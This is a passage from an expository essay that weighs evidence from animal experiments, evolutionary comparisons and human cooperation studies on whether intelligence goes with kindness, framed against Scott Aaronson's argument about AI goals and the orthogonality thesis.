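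Chimpanzees seemed much more generous in a different experiment. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, set up a juice fountain for three groups at a Zambian sanctuary. The juice ran only while a chimpanzee held down a button about five metres away, so the one at the button couldn't drink. The researchers analysed the 29 chimpanzees that pushed the button at least three times. These chimpanzees pushed more often and for longer when companions could drink than when nobody could reach the juice, and they pushed more over the weeks. After about a third of pushes, the pusher moved towards the fountain, apparently hoping for a share. Pushing still increased over time when the researchers excluded those pushes, but they acknowledge that the experiment can't show why the chimpanzees pushed.

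The three groups also differed from one another. In the groups that fed together more peacefully, members pushed more for others and less when no one was at the fountain. *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees* (van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues, 2023) then measured tolerance around food in 16 groups of the two species. An ape's group predicted its tolerance better than its species did.

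Differences like these are a problem for the 2014 comparison, in which 11 of the 15 species had only one group each. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) examines whether the conclusion would hold if the researchers had tested several groups of every species. The problem is larger when groups of the same species vary more. Suppose a group's score typically lies 30 percentage points from the average for its species. A species score based on one group would then be off by about 30 points, and one averaged over five groups by about 13.

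Such random errors weaken the measured correlation with every predictor, so they are more likely to hide a real pattern than to create a false one that favours shared care. In a sample this small, however, one unusual group can affect the result. Chimpanzees have the largest brains of the non-human species tested, but only one zoo group of them took part. If the sample had also included chimpanzee groups that were more generous, the negative effect of brain size would have been weaker and might have disappeared. It would take much more than that to make brain size a better predictor than shared care, because marmosets, which have small brains, also scored highly, and five groups of them were tested.

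### Crows, ravens and parrots

*Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* argues that the hypothesis needs testing in other animals, because shared care is limited in primates and more widespread elsewhere. Horn and colleagues adapted the group service test for the crow family and tested 72 birds from eight species. When a bird landed on a perch, it tipped a seesaw that brought food within reach of a companion at the other end. The bird on the perch got nothing and had to stay there until the companion had eaten. In one control there was no food, and in another a net covered the food.

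| Species | Cooperative breeder | Nesting | Birds in each group | Food delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Colonial | 5; 4 | 98%; 64% |
| Carrion crow | Yes | Territorial | 6 | 57% |
| Eurasian jackdaw | No | Colonial | 14 | 33% |
| Rook | No | Colonial | 12 | 2% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | Territorial | 3; 2 | 70%; 0% |
| Common raven | No | Territorial | 9 | 21% |
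| Large-billed crow | No | Territorial | 9 | 16% |
| Siberian jay | No | Territorial | 5; 3 | 0%; 0% |

Birds from cooperatively breeding species landed on the perch more often. When Horn and colleagues analysed the sexes separately, females helped more if their species bred cooperatively, and males helped more if their species nested in colonies. Tolerance at food, which was associated with generosity in the chimpanzees, didn't predict helping in these birds. Large-billed crows, for example, shared food most evenly of all the groups but delivered little.

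The result is suggestive but fragile. Only two of the species were cooperative breeders, and only 12 birds landed significantly more often in the test than in both controls. The percentages in the table count just those 12, so one bird accounted for the whole 70% in New Caledonian crows and another for the 21% in ravens. The researchers repeated the analysis leaving out one species at a time. Without the large-billed crows, cooperative breeding became only marginally important, and without the jackdaws, a model with no predictors was among the best. The Siberian jays were the only birds tested in the wild, which may be why they delivered nothing, but removing them hardly changed the results.

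Horn and colleagues did not include intelligence as a predictor, so their experiment is only indirect evidence on the linking claim. Ravens are the most informative case, because their physical and social skills parallel those of great apes. They will work with a partner when both get a reward, but in several earlier experiments, including choice tests and one in which birds could pass tokens, they showed no sign of wanting to benefit a partner when they got nothing in return. One would expect this of an animal that cooperates because it benefits from it.

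Other clever birds have been more helpful in experiments. Pinyon jays were prosocial in a choice test, but they do well at transitive inference, breed cooperatively and nest in colonies, and any of these traits could explain their helpfulness. Horn and colleagues also list African grey parrots among the birds with prosocial tendencies, and in 2020 Brucks and von Bayern reported that parrots voluntarily help each other to obtain food. Parrots are only distantly related to primates, so they are a useful extra case for the linking claim, although finding that a clever species helps isn't enough to show that cleverness is the reason.

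Cooperative breeders do not always pass either. Verspeek and colleagues list failures in meerkats, cotton-top tamarins, carrion crows and azure-winged magpies. All but the meerkats were in the samples that supported the hypothesis, which suggests the type of test can matter as much as the species.

### Comforting and helping on request

A defender of the linking claim could object that delivering food is a poor measure of kindness. Food makes animals competitive, and the group service test measures only unprompted help. Chimpanzees console companions after fights, share food and adopt orphans. In experiments, they have fetched objects that a person couldn't reach and passed useful objects to other chimpanzees without getting anything back.

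*The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* (Brocard, Berton and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests in which an animal can assist someone in need generally produce more prosocial responses than tests in which it chooses who gets a benefit. Verspeek and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the hypothesis about shared care: cooperative breeders must look for chances to feed others, while animals that raise their young alone may help only when someone signals a need. On this view, a chimpanzee that ignores the handle may still care about its companions but have had no prompt to act.

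Intelligence may also matter most for helping on request, because an animal has to work out what another is trying to do before it can give useful help. Verspeek and colleagues suggest that this is why sustained help of this kind appears only in species such as great apes, dolphins and elephants. If so, it is the best evidence from these experiments for a connection between intelligence and helping. The 2014 comparison could not have shown this connection through brain size, because the group service test was so easy.

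But the explanation concerns the ability to help. An animal that can't tell what a companion needs won't give the right help, however much it cares, so intelligence could increase helping without strengthening the motive. Intelligent apes also don't help reliably. In an experiment that Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016) discuss in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, bonobos showed no sign of helping, and the only apes that handed tools to distressed partners were orangutans, which are relatively solitary. Researchers still dispute whether chimpanzees that pass objects are trying to help.

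Brocard and colleagues tried to separate noticing kindness from acting on it. They showed 16 students and 4 chimpanzees short films of one individual grooming, hitting or otherwise interacting with another, and the viewers then touched one of the two on a screen. The researchers found no evidence that the species differed in how the kindness of an action affected their choices. Four chimpanzees is a very small sample, and touching an individual may show only which one drew the viewer's attention. If the result holds up, humans and chimpanzees perceive kindness similarly but differ in what they do about it, which is hard to explain by intelligence alone.

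People are also inconsistent across tests. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a choice test in which five-year-olds were not prosocial, seven-year-olds were prosocial only when they got the better reward themselves, and adults were generous in every condition. Chimpanzees behaved much like the seven-year-olds. Five-year-olds fell within the age range of the kindergarten groups in Zurich that were generous in the 2014 comparison. If that comparison had used this choice test, they would have made humans look selfish.

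### Did shared care make humans cooperative and clever?

Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik, in *Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution* (2009), proposed that shared care of the young contributed to human intelligence as well as human helpfulness. According to their cooperative breeding hypothesis, raising young together made animals more prosocial, which improved their performance in social tasks. This change had much larger consequences in human ancestors than in marmosets, because human ancestors already had the minds of apes, while marmosets had the brains of small monkeys. If the hypothesis is right, humans became kind because they shared the care of their young, not because they were intelligent, and their kindness then helped their intelligence to grow.

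Thornton and McAuliffe criticised the hypothesis in 2015, arguing that nothing about cooperative breeding should favour larger brains or better social cognition. In their reply, Burkart and van Schaik conceded that it poses no special mental challenges, but argued that it removes obstacles. On their account, helpers save the mother energy, which can go into offspring with bigger brains, and a tolerant group gives its members more opportunity to use the abilities they have.

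Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, answered that saved energy could equally go into more offspring, larger bodies or longer lives. Callitrichids seem to have used it for offspring, since they reproduce faster than any other primates and have small brains for their size. Lack of time is a poor explanation for their small brains, because their lineage separated from its non-cooperative relatives 20 to 22 million years ago, whereas humans and chimpanzees separated only about 6 million years ago. Cooperative breeding is about 30 million years old in the large group of birds that includes crows, and it is not associated with larger brains there either.

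Thornton and colleagues also doubted the link between shared care and helping. In the wild, adult callitrichids rarely give food to one another. They mostly give it to the young, who often have to beg for it and meet some resistance. An experiment in which adults feed adults may therefore measure something that plays no part in raising infants. Fathers in many species care for their young without help from the rest of the group, and Thornton and colleagues saw no reason why helpers should need a different motive from parents.

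*Marmoset prosociality is intentional* (Burkart and van Schaik, 2020) reports that marmosets pulled the board more when companions could get to the food, and held it until a companion had taken the food. In a related test, a marmoset that had pulled food within a partner's reach looked round at the partner if the partner didn't take it. Marmosets were also more likely to share with the young when no other adult was there. This is good evidence that the animals intend the food to reach others, which is close to what a prosocial drive requires. It doesn't show that shared care produced the motive, or explain why wild adults rarely give each other food.

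The latest version of the hypothesis gives shared care a more limited role in the evolution of larger brains. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, start from the fact that large brains develop slowly. A species whose young take longer to grow up will have fewer offspring, and may die out before it benefits from being clever. Helpers let mothers have children more often, so human ancestors could evolve larger brains without their birth rate falling too low.

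They also argue against a rival account in which evolution favoured earlier birth because a baby's brain learns more outside the womb. If that were so, premature babies who survive in good health should have an advantage. But in a study of 1.2 million Danish children, those born more prematurely had lower school grades at 15 or 16, even after the researchers allowed for illness and family background. Among the men for whom scores were available, those born more prematurely also had lower IQs at 18. Modern premature babies are an imperfect guide to ancient ones, but these results make it less likely that early birth came first.

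This version avoids part of the 2016 criticism, because if helpers only made large brains possible, the fact that marmosets never evolved them is unsurprising. But some other factor must explain why natural selection favoured larger brains in human ancestors, while callitrichids used the same help to have more young.

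## Intelligence that evolved more than once

Marmosets, chimpanzees and humans are all primates, so the dispute about shared care concerns a small part of the animal family tree. A defender of the linking claim can reply that intelligence also evolved elsewhere in that tree. If those origins were separate, they amount to several independent trials, and a result that recurred across them would be hard to attribute to a single ancestor.

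The table lists the usual cases. The dates are approximate.

| Lineage | Last common ancestor with apes | Evidence of intelligence | Social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes | – | Make tools, plan ahead | Mostly lasting groups |
| Elephants | 100 million years ago | Use tools, pull together to get food | Families of related females |
| Toothed whales | 90 million years ago | Use tools, coordinate to defend calves | Groups with long-term bonds |
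| Crows | 300 million years ago | Make tools, plan ahead | Pairs, often within groups |
| Parrots | 300 million years ago | Make tools, wait for better rewards | Pairs, usually within flocks |
| Cephalopods | 550 million years ago | Open jars, carry shelters | Solitary, or in anonymous schools |

In *Grow Smart and Die Young* (2019), Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues infer from the evolutionary distances between these lineages and the differences in their brains that intelligence evolved separately in each. Apes and whales rely on the cortex for complex thought, crows on a region called the nidopallium, and octopuses on the vertical lobe. The evidence for separate origins is weakest for crows and parrots, whose lineages may have split only about 60 million years ago and could have inherited some of the same advantages from their common ancestor.

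Besides being intelligent, members of the five vertebrate lineages live long, care for their young and form lasting bonds. Most cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) do none of these things, so they are the best test of whether intelligence can evolve without these traits.

### Why the octopus became clever

An octopus can have 500 million nerve cells. To eat a clam, it may pull the shell open, or drill a hole in it and inject poison, depending on the clam's size and species. In laboratories, octopuses have taken lids off jars and worked L-shaped food containers out of crevices. Veined octopuses carry pairs of coconut shells across open sand and assemble them into a shelter when they need one.

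These feats may require less thought than they seem. An octopus might carry coconut shells because it once escaped a predator by hiding in one, not because it is planning for the next attack. Amodio and colleagues warn that researchers have rarely studied the thinking behind such behaviour, so nobody can yet rank octopuses precisely against apes or crows.

Most cephalopods live for less than two years, and many die after breeding once. Octopus mothers guard their eggs but don't raise the young that hatch. This is puzzling because a large brain takes a lot of energy to grow and maintain, and biologists usually expect an animal to need a long life for the benefits to make up for it.

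Amodio and colleagues trace both the intelligence and the short lives of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish to the loss of their outer shell. About 530 million years ago, the shell of some snail-like animals became a float, and their descendants developed arms and a centralized brain. About 275 million years ago, the ancestors of octopuses lost the outer shell, while those of squid and cuttlefish enclosed it within their bodies. Without an outer shell, they could move into many new habitats, but predators ate far more of them. An animal that will probably be eaten soon does better to breed early than to invest in a long life, so their lives stayed short. Meanwhile, animals that behaved flexibly were better at escaping predators and catching difficult prey. Young cuttlefish, for example, flash false eyespots at predators that hunt by sight but flee at once from those that hunt by smell.

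Some comparisons support the explanation for short lives. Nautiluses, which kept their shells, live for up to 20 years. In the deep sea, where predators are scarce, one octopus species broods its eggs for more than 50 months. The explanation for intelligence is weaker. Sea slugs and their relatives also lost their shells, several times over, and evolved short lives but no large brains. Amodio and colleagues suggest that these animals' brains were too simple to begin with. That may be right, but it means the loss of a shell led to intelligence in only one group.

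*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test. It starts from a mathematical model in which a larger brain uses more energy but stores more useful knowledge. In most versions of the model, animals learn mainly by trial and error, but their brains can still grow large if the habitat is rich enough for the knowledge to make up for the energy the brain uses. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, searched 3,933 papers and assembled data on 79 species.

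After allowing for body size and ancestry, the researchers found that species living on or near the sea floor had larger brains than those in open water, by 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 1.07). Shallow-water species also tended to have larger brains than deep-water ones. Schooling species had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, by 0.26 standard deviations, but the interval (−0.60 to 0.17) includes zero, so there may be no difference.

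The study can't show that rich habitats caused the large brains, because animals with large brains may simply be better at exploiting such habitats. The data on predators were too patchy to test well whether predation drove intelligence. The measure of social life was also crude, since the social life of a squid in an anonymous school has little in common with that of an elephant in a family. The results do show that the usual association between large brains and social living is missing in the one group of intelligent animals that is only distantly related to vertebrates.

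### Octopuses in company

Octopuses are less solitary than commonly thought. Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues filmed 13 hunts in the Red Sea in which a day octopus foraged alongside several species of fish (*Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups*, 2024). Goatfish explored the reef, and the octopus largely determined whether the group moved on. It also punched fish, most often blacktip groupers, which did little of the searching and waited for prey to appear.

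An octopus hunting alone spread its web over rock or coral about 7.6 times every 100 seconds, for less than five seconds each time. When blue goatfish were present, it did so 2.4 times every 100 seconds, for almost 14 seconds each time. A field experiment with baited structures indicated that longer attempts meant food, so the octopus was apparently catching more with less effort. It could therefore manage its partners skillfully without needing to care about them.

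At Jervis Bay in Australia, where food is plentiful and shelter is scarce, gloomy octopuses live close together. Godfrey-Smith, Scheel and colleagues (2022), in *In the line of fire*, recorded 1,543 interactions among about ten of them in 21 hours of video. The octopuses fought, mated and reached for one another. They also threw silt, shells and algae 102 times by releasing the material over a jet of water. Seventeen of these throws hit another octopus. Some of the throws looked deliberate. In footage from the following year, one female threw material ten times and hit a neighbouring male five times, after he had repeatedly tried to mate with her.

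The larger Pacific striped octopus offers the best hint of a gentler social life. Earlier observers reported groups of up to 40. Caldwell, Ross and colleagues (2015), in *Behavior and Body Patterns of the Larger Pacific Striped Octopus*, kept 24 in captivity and let four pairs share tanks. One pair sometimes shared a den for days and seemed to eat the same prey, held between their beaks. But this was only one pair, and the researchers couldn't confirm that both animals were eating.

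These studies make it harder to claim that the octopus's mind evolved without social demands. Amodio and colleagues suggest that mating may have favoured intelligence, because a cephalopod's mate may also eat it. A male mourning cuttlefish can display courtship colours on the side of his body facing a female while imitating a female on the other side to deceive a rival. Such demands could make an animal clever without making it kind. None of the studies describes an octopus giving up something of its own to help another.

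### The social brain hypothesis and its rivals

Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis is the best-known version of the idea that group life produced intelligence. In a 1992 study, he compared 38 genera of primates. He divided the size of the neocortex, a brain region involved in learning and processing information, by the size of the rest of the brain. The ratio rose with average group size but showed no relationship with the amount of fruit in the diet. In his regression, Dunbar did not correct for how closely the genera were related.

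Later results were harder to reconcile. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien describes one study in which monogamous primates had the largest brains and another in which the largest brains belonged to species that live in groups with several males and several females. Both sets of researchers took their results as support for the social brain hypothesis. If the hypothesis fits either result, neither result gives it much support.

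DeCasien, Williams and Higham repeated the comparison of brain size with diet and social life in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), using more than 140 species and correcting for body size and ancestry. Fruit-eating species had larger brains than leaf-eating ones. Neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size. Fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so a good memory may help primates find it. Fruit also supplies more energy for a large brain than leaves do.

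Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, objected that the usual correction for ancestry assumes that each species adapts instantly to its present way of life. A monkey whose ancestors recently switched from fruit to leaves may still have the larger brain of a fruit-eater. They modelled 128 species as evolving gradually towards an optimal brain size that depended on diet and social life. In the best model, diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation that remained after accounting for body size. Brains tended to be smaller in leaf-eaters and larger in species with more complex societies. Whether diet or social life seems to explain brain size better therefore depends partly on how researchers assume that brains evolve.

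Outside primates, the link between social life and large brains often disappears. *Why big brains?* (2021) found evidence for both ecological and social explanations of brain size in primates, but only for ecological ones in carnivores. Basava and colleagues cite studies in which solitary mole-rats and reptiles had larger brains than social ones. Among whales and dolphins, the species with the largest brains live in mid-sized groups.

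Brain size is only a stand-in for intelligence, so MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, tested behaviour directly. They gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, an animal learned to find food in one place, then watched an experimenter move it and had to search in the new place. In the other, the animal learned to get food by reaching around the side of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal had to resist reaching straight for the visible food.

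Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, much better than brain volume relative to body size. Among primates, species with more varied diets did better, but species that live in larger groups did not.

Later work weakened the conclusion about brains. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds did about as well as great apes despite having much smaller brains. In *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks*, guppies also did well, although their brains are less than a hundredth the size of the smallest in the 36-species comparison. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025) describes a counterexample to the conclusion about diet, pheasants that did poorly on similar tasks but ate a wider range of foods.

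One possible explanation is that the tasks measure something too simple. Many researchers use "self-control" to mean turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, which is harder than stopping a movement. If guppies can pass the tasks, passing them is little evidence of the kind of intelligence that worries people about powerful minds.

Some evidence also supports group life as an explanation for intelligence. In *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024) combined 584 results from 103 studies covering 17 orders of animals, and found that more social animals tended to show more signs of intelligence, both between and within species. For example, in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018) report that Australian magpies in larger groups do better on cognitive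 tests.

Social life probably contributed to intelligence in some lineages, and food in more of them. But these studies all measured group living, which is a poor measure of kindness because animals in groups can benefit from deception and rivalry as well as from helping. Even a perfect correlation between group size and intelligence would therefore not prove that intelligence is linked to kindness.

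### How separate are separate origins?

Philosophers of biology, among them Russell Powell, distinguish contingency from convergence. An outcome is contingent if it depended on particular accidents of history and would have been different without them. It is convergent if lineages with different histories evolve it independently. A convergent trait may still depend on an accident in the ancestry those lineages share.

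Birds, bats and pterosaurs, for example, evolved wings separately, and each time the wing was a modified forelimb. All three had inherited forelimbs from the same distant ancestor. Insects fly without them, but someone who had studied only the other three groups might conclude that flight requires forelimbs.

Apes, elephants and whales became intelligent separately, but they all inherited milk and maternal care from early mammals. If concern for others grew out of care for the young, these three lineages provide only one independent starting point for it. Crows and parrots may provide a second. Octopuses would lack this starting point, because they became intelligent without raising their young.

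Even octopus intelligence did not evolve wholly independently of vertebrate intelligence. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates probably already had nerve cells and could probably learn from experience. Octopuses also evolved on the same planet as apes, under natural selection, so they don't help us infer what minds that did not evolve are like. Still, octopuses differ greatly from vertebrates. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) warns against imagining animal minds as lesser versions of our own, since an animal's body and surroundings shape what it learns and how. An octopus may have abilities that tests designed for primates would miss.

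Researchers' choice of animals is a further problem. Basava and colleagues point out that work on brain evolution has favoured species that resemble humans, either because they are closely related to us or highly social. This criticism also applies to the large meta-analysis, in which most of the studies were on primates, other mammals and birds, and the only invertebrates were insects.

Suppose there are twenty equally clever lineages, ten social and ten solitary. If researchers study nine of the social ones and two of the solitary ones, then nine of the eleven clever lineages they know about will be social. Intelligence will seem to be linked to social living even though the two are unconnected. More research on the same eleven lineages would not correct the mistake, but a search for other clever solitary animals might.

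### Counting the cases

Five of the six lineages in the table support a link between intelligence and social living, or four of five if crows and parrots count as one. Cephalopods are the clear exception. Orangutans, which are relatively solitary, are a partial exception within the apes.

The significance of finding that five of the six lineages are social depends on how common social living is among animals that are not especially clever. Herring and wildebeest, for example, also live in groups. If half of comparable lineages were social, at least five of six would be social by chance about 11% of the time. The figure would be about 0.5% if a quarter were social and 53% if three quarters were. The six lineages are also not a random sample, so even the 0.5% figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

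Fewer cases support a link with prosocial drives. Apes and parrots are reasonably good cases. The evidence for apes comes mainly from humans, since researchers still dispute what chimpanzees intend when they help, and the evidence for parrots comes from experiments with African greys. Elephants and dolphins are plausible but tentative cases, because much of the evidence comes from observing them in the wild, where it is difficult to rule out a benefit to the helper.

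In the crow family, azure-winged magpies are generous but ravens are unhelpful. Cephalopods are evidence against a link between intelligence and helpfulness, though a defender of the link could say they are not intelligent enough for it to apply. Marmosets are also evidence against it, because they help readily despite having small brains.

All four supporting lineages are also social, so we can't tell from them whether intelligence or social life produced the kindness. An animal that was intelligent, solitary and kind would be much better evidence for the linking claim. The orangutans that handed over tools come closest, but orangutans spend years with their mothers, and their ancestors may have been more social, so their helpfulness could still have come from social life.

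## Intelligence and cooperation among people

In animals, intelligence and social life are hard to separate because they usually occur together. Comparing people avoids part of this problem, since they all belong to the same social species but differ in intelligence. If more intelligent people are also kinder, differences in ancestry between species can't be the reason.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a blog post he wrote in 2023 while working on safety at OpenAI, Scott Aaronson argues that education has historically improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He thinks it widened their empathy and led to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He admits exceptions, such as A. Q. Khan, who would have done less harm if he had never learned to build nuclear weapons. But he argues that if intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, we would have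 to prefer that anyone who didn't already share our values stay ignorant.

He replaces the orthogonality thesis with what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks this would be unusual, and that intelligence and goals are normally this weakly related only when someone has made an effort to separate them.

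The name is a joke, but it has an exact meaning in statistics, where the correlation between two traits is the cosine of an angle. A correlation of zero means a right angle, and a correlation of 0.5 means 60 degrees. Aaronson doesn't give the size of his angle.

He calls the Second World War a civilization-scale test. In his account, the professors who became Nazis were mostly second-rate, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. The Allies had most of the great scientists, along with philosophers such as Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper, and he thinks they won partly because the more moral side attracted more thoughtful people.

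The fact that many leading physicists helped the Allies in the Second World War is a poor test of whether intelligence brings moral insight. The Nazis began dismissing Jewish academics in 1933, so many of these physicists had to leave whatever their moral views. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in physics, were committed Nazis. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union. And the war is only one case, however many scientists took part in it.

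Broader data on education provide only weak support. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* describes a review of studies from 1968 to 2024 that compared prosocial behaviour with income, education or perceived social rank. The average correlation was 0.065, which corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees.

### When cooperation pays

Economists have tested the connection directly with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used a version in which a player earned these points in each round:

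| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the partner does. Repetition can make cooperation pay, even for someone who doesn't care about the partner. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that the partner cooperates until the player defects and then defects for good. On average, the player earns

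48/(1 − δ) by always cooperating, and 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ) by always defecting.

When δ is 0.75, these come to 192 and 125 points, so a selfish player should cooperate.

The experiments involved 792 people, most of them students at the University of Warwick. In the main experiments, the researchers gave a reasoning test on one day and had high and low scorers play in separate sessions on another, without telling them why. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first, but over the session cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring group and stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring group.

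The details suggest that the difference came from skill. The low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them two points but ended a profitable arrangement. The high scorers punished defection at least as readily as the low scorers did. In the stag hunt, a game in which no one can gain by betraying a cooperative partner, both groups soon learned to cooperate and kept doing so. Proto and colleagues also report in their working paper that they asked players whether they had cooperated because it felt right or because it made them feel nice, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly.

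The researchers then lowered the chance of another round to 50%. Cooperating with the partner described above would still earn more, 96 points to 75, but trying it was riskier. In both versions, a player who tries to cooperate with someone who always defects loses 13 points. In the longer game, finding a cooperative partner gains 67 points, so the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of finding one is above 16%. In the shorter game, the gain is only 21 points, so the chance has to be above 38%. Cooperation in the shorter game was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session of high scorers. Proto and colleagues concluded that more intelligent people are not unconditional cooperators.

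They also sorted players by personality. More agreeable people, whom VoxEU's *Why societies cooperate* describes as having a "good heart", cooperated more at first, but the effect faded. Agreeableness, the trait closest to a prosocial drive, therefore had less lasting influence than intelligence, which is a reason not to treat cooperation in these games as a measure of kindness.

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) found a similar pattern in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college admissions test. Jones compared universities, which differ in many ways besides test scores, and the games were again ones in which cooperating can benefit a player.

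More intelligent players can also make cooperation harder. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players in a prisoner's dilemma about each other's intelligence. Cooperation fell because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners of lower intelligence.

### When there is no next round

People have no selfish reason to cooperate in a game they play only once, with a partner who will never learn who they are. In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) found that more intelligent people were more likely to defect in such a game. They argue that our ancestors rarely dealt with anyone anonymously and only once, and that more intelligent people find it easier to grasp that they are in this situation, while others act as if they might meet their partner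 again.

If that explanation is right, the less intelligent players weren't necessarily kinder, because some of them cooperated out of a mistaken sense that it would benefit them. But the result still fits poorly with the linking claim, because fewer of the more intelligent people chose to cooperate when they understood that it would bring them nothing.

*Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* describes research by Yamagishi and colleagues that suggests the same thing. People who consistently chose what was best for themselves tended to have higher IQs, but they may be selfish only when they expect no future consequences.

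Other one-off experiments are more favourable. Proto and colleagues discuss a trust game in which one player sends money to another, who can send some back. More intelligent people sent more when they went first. When they went second, they returned more than others did if their partner had sent a lot, and less if their partner had sent little. Returning money in a game that won't be repeated brings no later reward, so the larger returns are some evidence of a motive beyond self-interest. That motive looks more like fairness than general goodwill, since they returned less to ungenerous partners.

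Millet and Dewitte (2007) found that people who gave more than their share to a common fund were more intelligent than those who gave exactly their share or less. However, these participants had first seen their group miss its target twice, reaching 95% and then 98% of it. So giving extra may have been a sensible way to secure a benefit they would share.

Laboratory evidence on whether more intelligent people are more generous is mixed. In a 2023 working paper, the economists Elinder and Erixson cite four studies in which more intelligent people were less generous, three in which they were more generous and two that found no connection. Some of the studies used dictator games, in which one person decides how much money to give to another who has no say.

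### Gifts, votes and callousness

The strongest evidence for the linking claim among people comes from outside the laboratory. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) matched the intelligence scores of 1.2 million Swedes with official records from decades later. Almost all were men tested for military service at 18 or 19. People who scored one standard deviation higher, about 15 IQ points, were 40% more likely to give to charity, 31% more likely to vote in a European election and 14% more likely to own an environmentally friendly car. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 people of average intelligence gave to charity, 14 in 100 people one standard deviation above average would.

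More intelligent people may give and vote more only because their families encouraged it, so the researchers also compared twin brothers. *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the background twins share explained about half of the association across 5,786 pairs. The higher-scoring twin was still more likely to give and to vote, but the difference in car ownership was no longer significant. Income did not explain the association, though education explained part of it.

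Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) describes the findings as suggesting a "direct and profound impact" of intelligence. The twin comparison makes some direct effect plausible but doesn't establish it. The researchers identified twins by shared parents and date of birth, so the pairs included fraternal twins, who differ genetically. Genes that affect both test scores and generosity could account for some of the association that remained within twin pairs.

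A gift to charity is better evidence of a prosocial drive than cooperation in a repeated game. The state refunded a quarter of the value of larger gifts, but donations did not cluster at the amount needed to qualify, so the refund was probably not the main reason for giving. In a survey of about 600 of the men, those with higher scores described themselves as more altruistic. But Elinder and Erixson don't claim that giving, voting or buying a cleaner car is mainly prosocial. Less intelligent people may also help in ways that registers don't record, such as looking after a neighbour.

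If intelligence strengthened concern for others, callous people would tend to be less intelligent. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) combined 143 studies of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which all involve disregard for other people. None of the three traits was meaningfully related to intelligence. Clearer Thinking gives the range of correlations as −0.06 to 0.08, all within five degrees of Aaronson's right angle. An earlier review of 48 samples, *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection*, also found no consistent relationship. Clearer Thinking's own data on 701 people fit Aaronson's view better, with correlations of −0.20 for narcissism and −0.24 for sadism, but they come from a single sample.

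Antisocial behaviour, by contrast, is associated with lower intelligence. *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* reports that delinquents scored 8 IQ points below other young people on average. The gap was 17 points for those whose delinquency began in childhood and persisted, but only 1 point for those who were delinquent just in adolescence. Michels also found a small negative correlation between intelligence and the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy. Together, these results suggest that intelligence helps people stay out of trouble more than it makes them care about others, since a callous person who can foresee prison has a selfish reason to obey the law.

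### What human differences leave out

Even a perfect study of people would have a sampling problem. *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, a 2012 LessWrong post about Jones's result, points out that the sample covers only humans and concludes that the result has no implications for intelligent aliens or AI, which don't have our motivations. The Swedish study is far larger but has the same limit. Its 1.2 million people share the same basic human biology, nearly all were raised by other people, and they inherited laws, schools and moral traditions from earlier generations.

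A relationship that holds within one kind of thing need not hold across different kinds. Among sports cars, a more powerful engine usually means a higher top speed, but a freight locomotive has a more powerful engine than most sports cars and is much slower.

Suppose that H is how much someone helps, I is intelligence and E is concern for others. Intelligence might add to helping independently of concern, or it might make existing concern more effective:

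H = aE + bI, or H = cEI

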